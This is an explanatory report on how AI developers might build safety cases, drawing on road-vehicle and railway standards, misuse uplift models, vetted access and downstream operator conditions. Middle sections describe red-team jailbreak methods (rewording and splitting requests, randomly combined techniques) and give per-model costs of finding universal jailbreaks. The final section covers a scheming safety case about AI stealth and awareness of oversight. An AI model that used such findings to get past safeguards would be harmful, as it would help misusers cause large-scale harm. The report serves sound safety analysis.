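Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because the values determine what a driver may assume about other road users. IEEE 2846, a 2022 engineering standard, gives the assumptions a common form. For each driving scenario, it lists the quantities a safety model must bound, such as how hard the car in front may brake or how fast a neighbouring vehicle may drift sideways. The bounds should cover reasonably foreseeable behaviour, but the standard does not specify their values.

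One way to set bounds on road users' behavior is to record traffic. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) does this for four scenarios, so that each bound has a measurable rate of occurrence. This is better than just calling a bound "reasonable", because a reader can ask how often drivers exceed it. The paper leaves motorways, junctions, roundabouts and hidden road users for later work.

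Recordings show what drivers commonly do, but they are a poor guide to rare behaviour. If nobody exceeds the bound in 1,000 hours of recorded driving, the true rate could still be as high as three times in 1,000 hours, by the arithmetic used earlier for air crashes. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a car meets braking beyond its assumed limit once in 100,000 hours, and that one in a hundred such events kills somebody. That is one death in ten million hours, which is ten times better than the human record but a hundred times worse than the target that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set. Confirming that such braking occurs no more than once in 100,000 hours would take about 300,000 hours of recordings without a single case.

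### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake by themselves on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing lanes of traffic. It came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The regulation originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h and now allows up to 130 km/h.

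Under the regulation, the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It must also avoid any other collision if it can do so safely without causing a new one. Engineers still need to know which collisions are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) is one attempt to define them numerically. The regulation itself relies on specific tests and a simulated driver.

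When the car in front brakes, the UN test is stricter than RSS. The system has to avoid a collision even if the other car brakes as hard as it physically can, unless that car has just cut in and used up the following distance. At 60 km/h the minimum gap is 26.7 m, whereas the RSS formula gives about 44 m with the values above and 8 m/s² for the car in front. A vehicle can meet the UN requirement at the shorter distance only if it reacts faster or brakes harder than the car in the example. The regulation thus relies on the vehicle's own performance, which the maker can test, instead of on the driver ahead limiting how hard they brake.

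Cutting in is harder to deal with, because a driver can always do it too late for anyone to respond. The system must avoid the collision if three conditions hold. The other car is slower and keeps its speed. Its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s before its front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. And at that moment the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, satisfies

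time to collision > closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m. The gap shrinks by 3.5 m during a delay of 0.35 s, then by another 8.3 m while the automated vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² to match the other vehicle's speed. The system must therefore cope with a driver who cuts in 12 m ahead, but it does not have to if the gap is 11 m, or if the driver cuts in and brakes at the same time. Even in those cases, it must not switch itself off or unreasonably change how it drives.

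An annex gives guidance on which crashes count as preventable, using simulations of a "competent and careful" human driver. In one of its two models, the driver can only brake. This driver notices a cut-in once the other car has moved more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 s to judge the risk and 0.75 s to start braking, and needs another 0.6 s to reach a deceleration of about 0.77 g. If the simulated driver crashes, the scenario counts as unpreventable. The driver in the other model anticipates danger and slows down gently beforehand. This driver avoids more crashes, so using the second model sets a more demanding standard for the vehicle.

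The anticipating driver also depends on the assumption that the driver of the other car brakes at no more than 7 m/s². Yet the annex's example for the driver who only brakes includes cars that slow down at 1 g, or 9.8 m/s², so the bound of 7 m/s² is a choice, and real cars can exceed it.

It is also unclear how well the models represent careful drivers. When researchers replayed 38 near-crashes from real traffic in simulation, the models behaved rather differently from the human drivers, and one model generally braked later. Using a model that brakes late as the benchmark means classing some crashes as unpreventable that an ordinary driver would have avoided.

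The rule for changing lanes assumes that other drivers break the law. If the sensors detect nobody approaching in the next lane, the system must assume that a car is just beyond their range, driving 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. It may pull out only if that car would not have to brake harder than 3 m/s². For a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 100, this requires a gap of about 43 m when the manoeuvre starts. The rule still relies on the speeding driver to take some care and brake a little.

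Some people drive faster than that, especially where there is no speed limit. A supplement adopted in 2025 allows ordinary lane changes only on roads where the system can judge how fast another vehicle is approaching and cope with it (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2025). So if a maker cannot justify an assumption about other drivers on some road, the system may not make these lane changes there. An AI developer could similarly withhold fine-tuning access wherever it cannot say how badly a customer might behave.

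### The new UN rules of 2026

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft regulation, provisionally number 185, is not yet in force. Countries have six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026). The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but describes them as a beginning, not definitive validation of the technology.

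The co-chair of the group that drafted the new rules said they rely more on the maker's safety management, safety case and on-road monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The maker now has to present an argument that includes its assumptions about other road users, which brings vehicle regulation closer to the way frontier AI developers work.

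The vehicle must still be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal for applying this standard, under which makers would explain how they determine it. They could use different approaches and would not have to treat any one as better than the others. The broader guidance was still a draft when it was due before the UN working party in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

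Flexible rules make it harder to design a vehicle that can handle only a 12 m cut-in. But a manufacturer that chooses its own benchmark driver can choose one who reacts slowly, just as an AI developer that relies on its own red team to define the attacker can assume a weak one. Much will depend on whether approval authorities can and will challenge the manufacturer's choice.

### Scenarios that nobody has thought of

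The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle is broken but the design cannot handle a situation or somebody misuses the vehicle. Engineers call this field the safety of the intended functionality.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers test the known hazardous scenarios and improve the design until the risk is acceptable. They also search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example through long drives on public roads and simulations with randomly varied traffic, and treat any they find the same way.

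No search can show that the list is complete, so the maker sets a target in advance, such as a number of hours without a new kind of hazardous event, and argues that whatever remains unknown is rare enough to accept. The maker also continues monitoring after the vehicle goes on sale. This is a sensible way to deal with unmodelled actions, but the argument is statistical, so it has the same mileage problem that led Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues to look for a proof. It also depends on future traffic resembling the traffic in the tests, and a new kind of electric scooter, for example, could introduce behaviour that no past drive contains.

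ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the maker did not intend but that ordinary human behaviour makes likely. For an automated car, this includes a driver who stops paying attention while the system still needs supervision. *Simulation-Based Application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (2025) applies the standard to such cases. UN Regulation 157 also requires makers to guard against driver misuse, so it is not enough for the manual to tell drivers to pay attention.

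One of the crashes cited in that work happened near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A car under automated control hit a lorry that had turned across its path, killing the car's driver. American investigators found that the lorry driver had failed to give way, and that the car's driver had relied too heavily on the automation and had not reacted.

### Avoiding blame and avoiding harm

If the only aim were to avoid causing crashes, an engineer could blame the lorry driver for the Williston crash and leave the car unchanged, even though the crash killed the car's driver. Much of the dispute over Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is about how far proving that a car won't be to blame for a crash counts as evidence that it is safe.

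Supporters point out that no car can guarantee more through its own actions. According to *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018), avoiding every situation in which others could hit the car is neither meaningful nor possible. The paper describes a different method, in which the car calculates everywhere other road users could go, excluding movements for which they alone would be responsible. Engineers who do not use RSS therefore also exclude some bad behaviour from their models.

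RSS also gives every road user a standard they can meet on their own. If all of them met it, there would be no crashes, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia". *Vision Zero* (2019) extends the approach to systems that assist human drivers and offers formal guarantees "when all agents comply with RSS".

Critics reply that this condition is false on every public road. People speed, and children run out from behind parked vans. RSS has rules for pedestrians, such as requiring a car on a residential street to drive so that it can stop at least 50 cm short of one, but these rules rely on assumptions about how pedestrians move. Other premises can also fail, for example if the road is more slippery than the car estimates, or if the software misreads the layout of a building site even though the sensors work perfectly. The proof remains valid in these cases, but it applies to a simpler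 world than the one the car is driving in. Proposals to prove AI systems safe against a mathematical model of the world depend on their premises in the same way.

The critics are right that one fleet can be to blame for fewer crashes than another and still be involved in more harm. In an invented example, two fleets each drive for a million hours. The first causes one crash, and other drivers hit it nine times. The second causes two crashes, but other drivers hit it only three times because it spots reckless drivers early and keeps clear of them. The first fleet is to blame for fewer crashes but is involved in ten, twice as many as the second.

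RSS partly addresses this problem with its fifth rule, which requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. The regulation contains a similar duty. However, the proof of the following distance relies partly on each car being responsible only for what is in front of it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that a duty to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind could conflict with the duty to brake for the car ahead. Engineers would then have to analyse all the vehicles together, which takes more computing and a different kind of proof. Dividing responsibility this way keeps the mathematics manageable, but it leaves out some of the ways a careful driver protects people from the mistakes of others.

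Regulators can ask about causes without asking who was at fault. A May 2026 proposal from the engineering association SAE, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require makers to find the root cause of any collision involving the automated system during testing. If the system had played a role, they would have to show before approval what they had done about it. For example, if the system brakes for a shadow and the car is hit from behind, the system has played a role, even if a court would blame the driver behind.

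In a safety case, the RSS proof is best treated as covering only part of the total risk, the part that remains while other drivers stay within the assumed bounds. The developer still has to estimate how often drivers exceed those bounds and what happens when they do, as in the earlier calculation for customers with fine-tuning access. Similarly, an AI developer who shows that every harmful use of its model broke the terms of service has shown only who is to blame, but the threshold proposed by Clymer and colleagues counts catastrophes regardless of who causes them. The AI developer also has less chance to correct its estimate. Drivers exceed their bounds often, and the damage is usually limited, so engineers can learn from crashes and adjust the numbers. A single customer who goes beyond what the AI developer assumed could cause the catastrophe that the safety case was meant to rule out.

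## Can a developer assume that users will keep to its rules?

A developer can't assume that all users will keep to its rules, because some intend harm that the rules already forbid. It might still expect little misuse because users have promised to follow the rules, because it vets users and deters dishonest ones, or because its safeguards stop those who try. Each of these reasons needs different evidence.

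### Promises, deterrence and prevention

A user's promise to follow the rules is the weakest reason to assume that they will, because someone who intends a serious crime loses little by also breaking a usage policy. AI developers prohibit the use of their tools for terrorism, but Boko Haram militants used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, including to design explosive devices, according to University of Cambridge research described in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. We can't calculate a rate of rule-breaking from that number, because it excludes everyone Anthropic did not catch. A usage policy still helps honest users understand the limits and gives the developer grounds to close an account. But a safety case has to include an estimate of what dishonest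 users will do, and their promises don't help predict that.

Deterrence is harder to dismiss but also hard to measure, because people who give up for fear of getting caught leave no trace in the developer's records. The developer can at least count the banned users who come back. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, the company banned accounts that had reached Claude through an intermediary platform that got round its regional restrictions. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports that the operator later regained access with new identities.

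Deterrence also depends on who is being deterred. The research organisation RAND (2026) expects that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone individual, but that a well-funded group is more likely to respond to higher costs or a greater chance of getting caught. Evidence that bans discourage curious amateurs therefore doesn't show that they discourage anyone else.

The claim that safeguards prevent misuse is the easiest to test before release, because the developer can pay people to attack the safeguards and record how far they get. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In the first, an inability argument, the developer argues that the model can't do the dangerous task. Once the model can do it, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards keep misusers from accessing the capability.

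### How testers measure the effort of misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how such an argument could work. Its hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that, without safeguards, could give real help with some kind of large-scale harm. The developer must show that, with the safeguards in place, the expected harm stays below a threshold.

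The developer has trained the assistant to refuse harmful requests, and classifiers check every request and response. Users must prove their identity, which makes it harder for a banned user to open a new account, and staff report the worst cases to the authorities. The developer also pays for reports of jailbreaks and updates its models every 24 hours to resist the ones it learns about. None of this would work for a model that people can download, because they could remove the safeguards.

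The developer then measures how much effort it takes to get past all this:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represent what a misuser would need to ask.
2. A red team tries to get the assistant to answer them. Testers can reword the requests, split them up and start with the easiest, and they can use any jailbreak they find online. Each answer gets a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the answer the assistant would give without safeguards.
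3. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent evading the safeguards.
4. The developer adds time for bans. Testers keep their accounts during the main test, since repeated bans would leave them little time to look for jailbreaks, but they learn when they would have lost an account and pay a penalty in time. A separate team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get round the identity checks. Experts estimate the effect of illegal methods, which the team cannot try.
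5. The developer combines the curves and extends them into a single trend.

The trend is a cautious estimate only if the testers are at least as good at finding jailbreaks as real misusers, and try as hard. A lazy tester takes longer to find a jailbreak, which makes the assistant look safer. Clymer and colleagues therefore want contractors to earn a bonus for success and own no shares in the developer, and they would drop contractors who do much worse than the rest. These rules reduce the pressure on testers to imagine attackers whom the developer can already stop. But the developer still chooses the testers, and its experts write the requests.

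### Turning effort into expected harm

An uplift model converts the results into an amount of harm. "Uplift" is the extra ability to cause harm that people gain from the AI. At its simplest, the calculation multiplies three numbers, which are invented here. Suppose that 100 people a year make a determined attempt, 5% of them get past the safeguards, and 1% of those succeed in causing the harm:

100 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05 harmful events a year

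A rate of 0.05 events a year is one event every 20 years. An analyst who assumes only 10 attempts gets 0.005, or one every 200 years, for the same system. If the threshold were 0.01 events a year, the developer would fail with the higher number of attempts and pass with 10. To get the same reduction by improving its safeguards, the developer would have to cut the share of people who get past them from 5% to 0.5%.

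The model by Clymer and colleagues replaces the two percentages with curves over time. It uses these quantities:

- a is the expected number of attempts per year.
- D is the expected damage from a successful attempt.
- f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying.
- p(t) is the chance that someone succeeds after spending time t.

The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

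where the integral is the average chance of success, given how long people persist. Experts estimate p(t) once for a world without the assistant and once for an assistant without safeguards. The uplift is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant, so it is a marginal risk, measured against a world in which the developer released nothing.

Safeguards enter the model as a delay. Say a novice can make use of Q answers a day. Without safeguards, getting r answers takes r/Q days. With safeguards it also takes E(r) days of looking for ways round them, so the novice reaches the same chance of success later:

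p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q)

For example, if evasion adds three days to each day of useful work, a novice needs 80 days to get as far as an unrestricted user gets in 20. The table shows how this delay affects three groups of people, again with invented numbers.

| Time people are willing to spend | Share of attempts | Chance of success without safeguards | Chance of success with safeguards |
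|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 50% | 1% | 0 |
| 40 days | 40% | 4% | 0 |
| 80 days | 10% | 10% | 1% |

An attempt's average chance of success is 3.1% without safeguards and 0.1% with them. The safeguards work because most people give up before getting past them, so the result depends on how many people keep trying. If 20% of attempts last 80 days and 30% last 40 days, the chance of success with safeguards doubles to 0.2%.

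In the full model, E(r) varies from person to person, because one person may search for months for a universal jailbreak (one that works on almost any request) while another finds one on the first day. Whoever has one faces hardly any delay.

### What the calculation assumes about misusers

The model uses a fixed number of attempts each year, spread evenly over time, and the developer gets the number by asking experts. Some evidence exists, but it is hard to use. In 30 days of activity, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts that might contribute to biological weapons, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Anthropic said it could not be certain whether the people involved intended harm. At that pace there would be about 425 efforts a year, though this counts long projects more than once and misses any that Anthropic did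 not detect. If one in forty were malicious, there would be about 10 malicious attempts a year, and if one in four were, about 100.

The number of attempts may also depend on the model. Clymer and colleagues assume that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra raises the possibility that a model could motivate someone to cause harm. News that a model is good at biology might also encourage people to try who otherwise wouldn't have.

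The misuser in this safety case is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The safety case relies on a separate claim that the assistant cannot add much risk in any other way, and the evidence for that claim is expert judgement about capability test results. The calculation leaves out skilled people and wealthy groups altogether, which matters if the claim is wrong. That is a real possibility, because Anthropic described the people in its five biological cases as working scientists. They may all have had legitimate aims, but the analysis would not cover any who did not.

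The model counts people as making an attempt only if they spend more than two weeks on it, and assumes that nobody can succeed in less time. It also assumes that a novice gains nothing from asking more than a fixed number of questions a day. Experts estimate both the number of attempts and how long people will keep going.

The developer also assumes restraint elsewhere in the argument. As evidence that the safeguards will stay in place, it says that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove them. It dismisses the risk that someone has tampered with the training data, arguing that nobody capable of this would plausibly want to help novices make pathogens. Both arguments depend on judgements about motives, although the safety case otherwise tries to rely on prevention.

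Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the model's assumptions are false, but say that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. This is reasonable for the number of useful questions a day, where a developer can choose a figure so high that nobody would dispute it. It works less well for the number of attempts, because nothing in the model limits how high a cautious estimate should go. Clymer and colleagues themselves warn that estimates that are too cautious would "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly. They also call the uplift calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

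### How much safeguards cost to evade

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), who work with the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, measured something close to the evasion effort in this model. In June and July 2026 they tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. They assembled 1,500 candidate jailbreaks, mostly from publicly known techniques. A computer generated 1,000 of these by combining techniques at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

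The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Running every candidate jailbreak on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tested each one on eight requests per area, then 24, and kept it only if it worked on at least half. The team then tested the remaining candidates on all 72. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in an area.

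| Model | Universal jailbreaks found by random search | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | at least $14,200 in any one area, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | at least $14,200 in any one area, if one exists |

The first two costs are averages, calculated as the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The other two come from the same arithmetic as the air-crash example. If a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 exists, the team is 95% confident that an attacker using its method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it.

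The novice whom Clymer and colleagues describe may have almost $30,000. That would pay for hundreds of searches against Grok 4.5 and is about twice the lower bound on the cost for the two strongest models. The true cost for those models could be far higher, but the test does not show that it exceeds the novice's budget.

Two companies' safeguards thus differ in cost by a factor of at least 50, so a developer can't use another's figure in its own safety case. A misuser refused by one model might also turn to another with weaker safeguards. A single figure per model isn't enough either, because results can vary by subject. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, but it found many in other areas for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

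The costs cover the price of using the models for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They leave out the attacker's time, the accounts lost to bans and the risk of arrest, all of which would make evasion harder. On the other hand, the team excluded attacks that adjust to a model's responses, and these can be more powerful. The automated scoring missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-checked sample. The team did not test whether the answers were accurate, so the results show how easily people can get an answer but not how much it would help them.

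### How much the answers help a novice

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience for an eight-week randomised trial in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 of them could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

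Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The people with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and got further through almost every stage of the work. An analysis of all five tasks, which the team added afterwards, estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

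The main result does not prove that AI gives novices no help. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but there were so few successes in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers running such studies decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, then check whether the data rule it out. Their example of an effect that matters is a fivefold increase. The trial's interval lies well below that, but a developer close to its threshold would also have to worry about a 2.6-fold increase.

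A real attempt at misuse would be harder than the trial in some ways and could be easier in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and never had to combine the tasks into one project. But they used models from mid-2025 and had only four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

In the uplift model, these findings are relevant to the gap between the success curves with and without AI. The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 is wide, but its highest value is less than four times its lowest. The result of the invented calculation changed by a factor of ten when the analyst assumed 10 attempts instead of 100, and no laboratory trial can determine the number of attempts.

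### What happens when attackers adapt

A safety case that a developer writes before release describes attackers as they were at the time. Afterwards, far more people can look for jailbreaks, and they can share what they find. Clymer and colleagues respond by making the argument depend on continued testing. The developer follows three policies:

- It does not release the assistant if the estimated risk is above the threshold.
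- It keeps testing the safeguards for as long as the assistant is available, and testers search social media and black markets for new jailbreaks.
- If the estimate is heading above the threshold, it repairs the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

So the developer claims only that risk will stay below the threshold for the next month, and it reopens the safety case if a test result is bad. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this continuous signal of risk as the way to deal with new methods of evading safeguards.

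Clymer and colleagues simulated a release in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard, to check whether a developer that reacts within a month is quick enough. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices who had just gained full access still needed time to use it. A developer that reacted within a month would have had two months to spare.

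The expected harm from a jailbreak depends on how quickly the developer fixes it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a universal jailbreak lets everyone past the safeguards for one month of the year, while 5% get past in the other eleven. The yearly average is then about 13%, and the expected number of harmful events rises from 0.05 to 0.13. If the developer fixes the jailbreak within a day, the expected number is only 0.053. The reply that developers can update their safety cases quickly therefore has some force, provided they find the jailbreak soon after misusers do.

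The argument that a developer can repair its safeguards in time has less force when harm happens quickly. Clymer and colleagues consider projects that take weeks or months, and they leave faster threats as an open problem. The simulation also assumes that people work at a steady pace, but a misuser who expects the gap to close tomorrow has a reason to ask everything today and save the answers, which remain usable after the repair.

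Fixes may also work in some areas and not in others. The red-teamer working with Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, the red-teamer found about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more. The team attributes the strongest safeguards it tested to more than a year of repeated improvement.

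Continued testing also updates only part of the calculation. A red team can discover that evasion has become easier, but not that more people are trying or that they have become more patient. In the simulation, the number of attempts stays the same after a jailbreak becomes public, although the publicity might tempt more people to try. To notice such changes, the developer has to watch its real users, as Anthropic did when it counted research efforts.

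### Vetted access in late 2026

Developers have begun to offer some capabilities only to people they have vetted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run such programmes, according to The Irish Times. In cybersecurity, the same request may come from a criminal or from someone paid to protect a network, and a model that refuses both is of little use to the person protecting the network.

OpenAI introduced its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and expanded it in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (Help Net Security, *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, 2026). Individuals verify their identity online, and companies apply through an OpenAI representative. In August, OpenAI divided access under a related programme, Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red also covers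 offensive tasks (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*).

On the newer models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI reduces refusals only for users who have Red approval and have switched Daybreak on for the request. Blue users get the standard safeguards on these models. When reviewing an application, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the intended use, the risk, and whether the applicant can help improve security more widely. Some safeguards remain even after approval, and users may not resell their access or share it with outsiders.

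Biology has similar arrangements. OpenAI restricts access to its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, and in May began sponsoring access for vetted developers who build tools against pandemics (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*). Google DeepMind is looking to provide trusted access to its Gemini models through a new British AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

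Vetting is better evidence than a promise, because the developer has checked something. To use it in a safety case, the developer needs to know how often it approves the wrong person and how often someone else gets control of an approved account. Small error rates can matter, because approved users face weaker safeguards. Suppose a developer approves 5,000 people, and each year one in a thousand misuses the access or loses control of the account. If the remaining safeguards stop none of these five attempts and 1% succeed, there are 0.05 harmful events a year, as many as from the 100 unvetted attempts in the earlier calculation. The success rate is probably higher than 1% here, since the approved users are professionals.

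Identity checks also cannot show what a person intends. The working scientists in Anthropic's biological cases might well have passed one. One of the cases was linked to a military research institute, although the grant application described the researchers as civilians. The ban on passing access to outsiders also relies on users keeping a promise, so the developer has to enforce it by monitoring how people use the model. OpenAI may therefore limit its more permissive models where it cannot see how people use them, especially when customers reach them through another company's platform and OpenAI knows less about who is asking and why.

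## Can a developer rely on the companies that build on its model?

Most companies that build products on an AI model want those products to be safe, so the developer has less reason to worry about their intentions than about those of someone looking for a jailbreak. The bigger risk is that a downstream operator may never learn what the developer assumed about how people would use the model, or may learn it and be unable to meet those assumptions. The car and railway industries, which also combine parts from many companies, have procedures for this problem in which the maker of a part writes down its assumptions and the buyer proves that they hold.

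### Parts designed for no particular car

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles. Usually, a car maker gives its supplier the vehicle's safety goals and the supplier designs a part to meet them. But a chip maker sells the same chip to many customers and can't wait for each to finish designing a car. The standard therefore allows a "safety element out of context", a safety-related component that its maker develops without a particular vehicle in mind. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) explains that the supplier makes justified assumptions in place of the missing details, derives the component's safety requirements from them, and bases its design, analysis and testing on those requirements.

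Assumptions of use are conditions that the buyer of a component has to meet. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of the chip maker Microchip's documentation, makes the system integrator (the company that builds the component into a larger system) responsible for verifying and fulfilling all of them. The chip maker therefore argues that the chip is safe enough if these conditions hold. Only the integrator can show that they do.

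Suppose, to invent an example, that a chip maker assumes a separate circuit will restart its chip within 50 milliseconds if the chip stops responding. A brake supplier buys the chip, tests its own circuit and finds that a restart takes 80 milliseconds. According to Embitel, an engineering company, a discrepancy like this starts a formal change process under the standard. Engineers work out its effect on the vehicle's safety goals and then have three options:

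- They can accept the difference, if they can show that the brakes tolerate an interruption of 80 milliseconds.
- They can change the system around the chip, for instance by fitting a faster circuit.
- They can have the chip changed, in which case the chip maker must redo every part of its analysis that used the figure of 50 milliseconds.

Until somebody does one of these things, the chip maker's safety argument does not cover that car.

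Longer supply chains make this harder. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) discusses how hard it is to divide safety work among the car maker, its direct suppliers and the semiconductor companies that supply them. If the chip maker sets a condition on the car's power supply, for example, the brake supplier cannot meet it alone and has to pass it on to the car maker. The same can happen with AI when a company builds an assistant on someone else's model and sells it to other businesses. The condition then has to reach a business that may have no contract with the model's developer.

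The corresponding European standard for railway signalling electronics is EN 50129, available in Britain as BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026). Its safety-related application conditions serve the same purpose as assumptions of use. Barrett and colleagues, who want AI developers to adopt the practice, describe these conditions as the explicit assumptions under which a claim about a component holds, and the obligations the claim places on the integrator.

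Railways also have rules about what happens after installation. Under the *Clarification note on safe integration* (2022), guidance from the EU's railway agency, ERA, anyone who adds or modifies an element of the railway must assess the risk and show that the element fits in safely, however minor the change. Somebody outside the two companies may also look at the result. Ireland's rail regulator, CRR, has a template for project safety cases and treats EN 50129 and its companion standards as current best practice.

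### A condition for an AI that pays invoices

An AI developer could write conditions of the same kind. In this example, all the numbers are invented:

1. A developer tests a model that reads invoices and prepares payments. One in 2,000 of the payments it prepares would go to a fraudster who has forged an invoice. The developer claims that no more than one payment in 100,000 will actually reach a fraudster, on the condition that a person approves each payment and that these people catch at least 98% of the fraudulent ones.
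2. An operator builds the model into its accounting system, which makes 5,000 payments a day. Two clerks approve them in eight-hour shifts, which gives them about 11.5 seconds per payment. To check the condition, the operator hides 200 forged invoices among the real ones. The clerks catch 170 of them, or 85%.
3. The condition does not hold, so the developer's claim does not apply to this operator.

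The claimed rate and the real one are

0.0005 × 0.02 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

0.0005 × 0.15 = 0.000075, or 7.5 in 100,000

At 5,000 payments a day, the operator would lose money to a fraudster about every three days instead of every 20.

The operator has the same three options as the brake engineers. It can accept the losses if they are small and the bank can usually recover them. It can hire more clerks, or restrict the model to paying suppliers it has paid before. Or it can ask the developer to improve the model or set a condition that two clerks can meet. Either change would require the developer to run new tests and revise its safety case.

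If the developer had written only "a person approves each payment", the operator would have passed even with a clerk who clicked "approve" 5,000 times a day without reading anything. The actual condition is useful because it includes a result that the operator can measure without much expense. If the clerks had caught all 200 forgeries, the rule of three used earlier for air crashes would put their miss rate at no more than 1.5%, with 95% confidence, and the operator would have met the condition.

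A condition can also fail because it describes the official procedure and not what people do. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from intensive care. The hospital's procedure tells nurses to have a written prescription before they give an intravenous drug. In an emergency, the nurse may have to give the drug at once, and a busy doctor may ask the nurse to go ahead, promising to write the prescription later. A developer who hasn't watched the ward at work would not know this and might wrongly assume that a prescription always exists. Enforcing that assumption in software could delay urgent treatment.

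### A safety case that depends on Google

In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published a safety case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developer does not share. They argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm this way. Situational awareness means that the model understands its own circumstances, including how people oversee it, and can use that knowledge. The researchers then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked what it would need.

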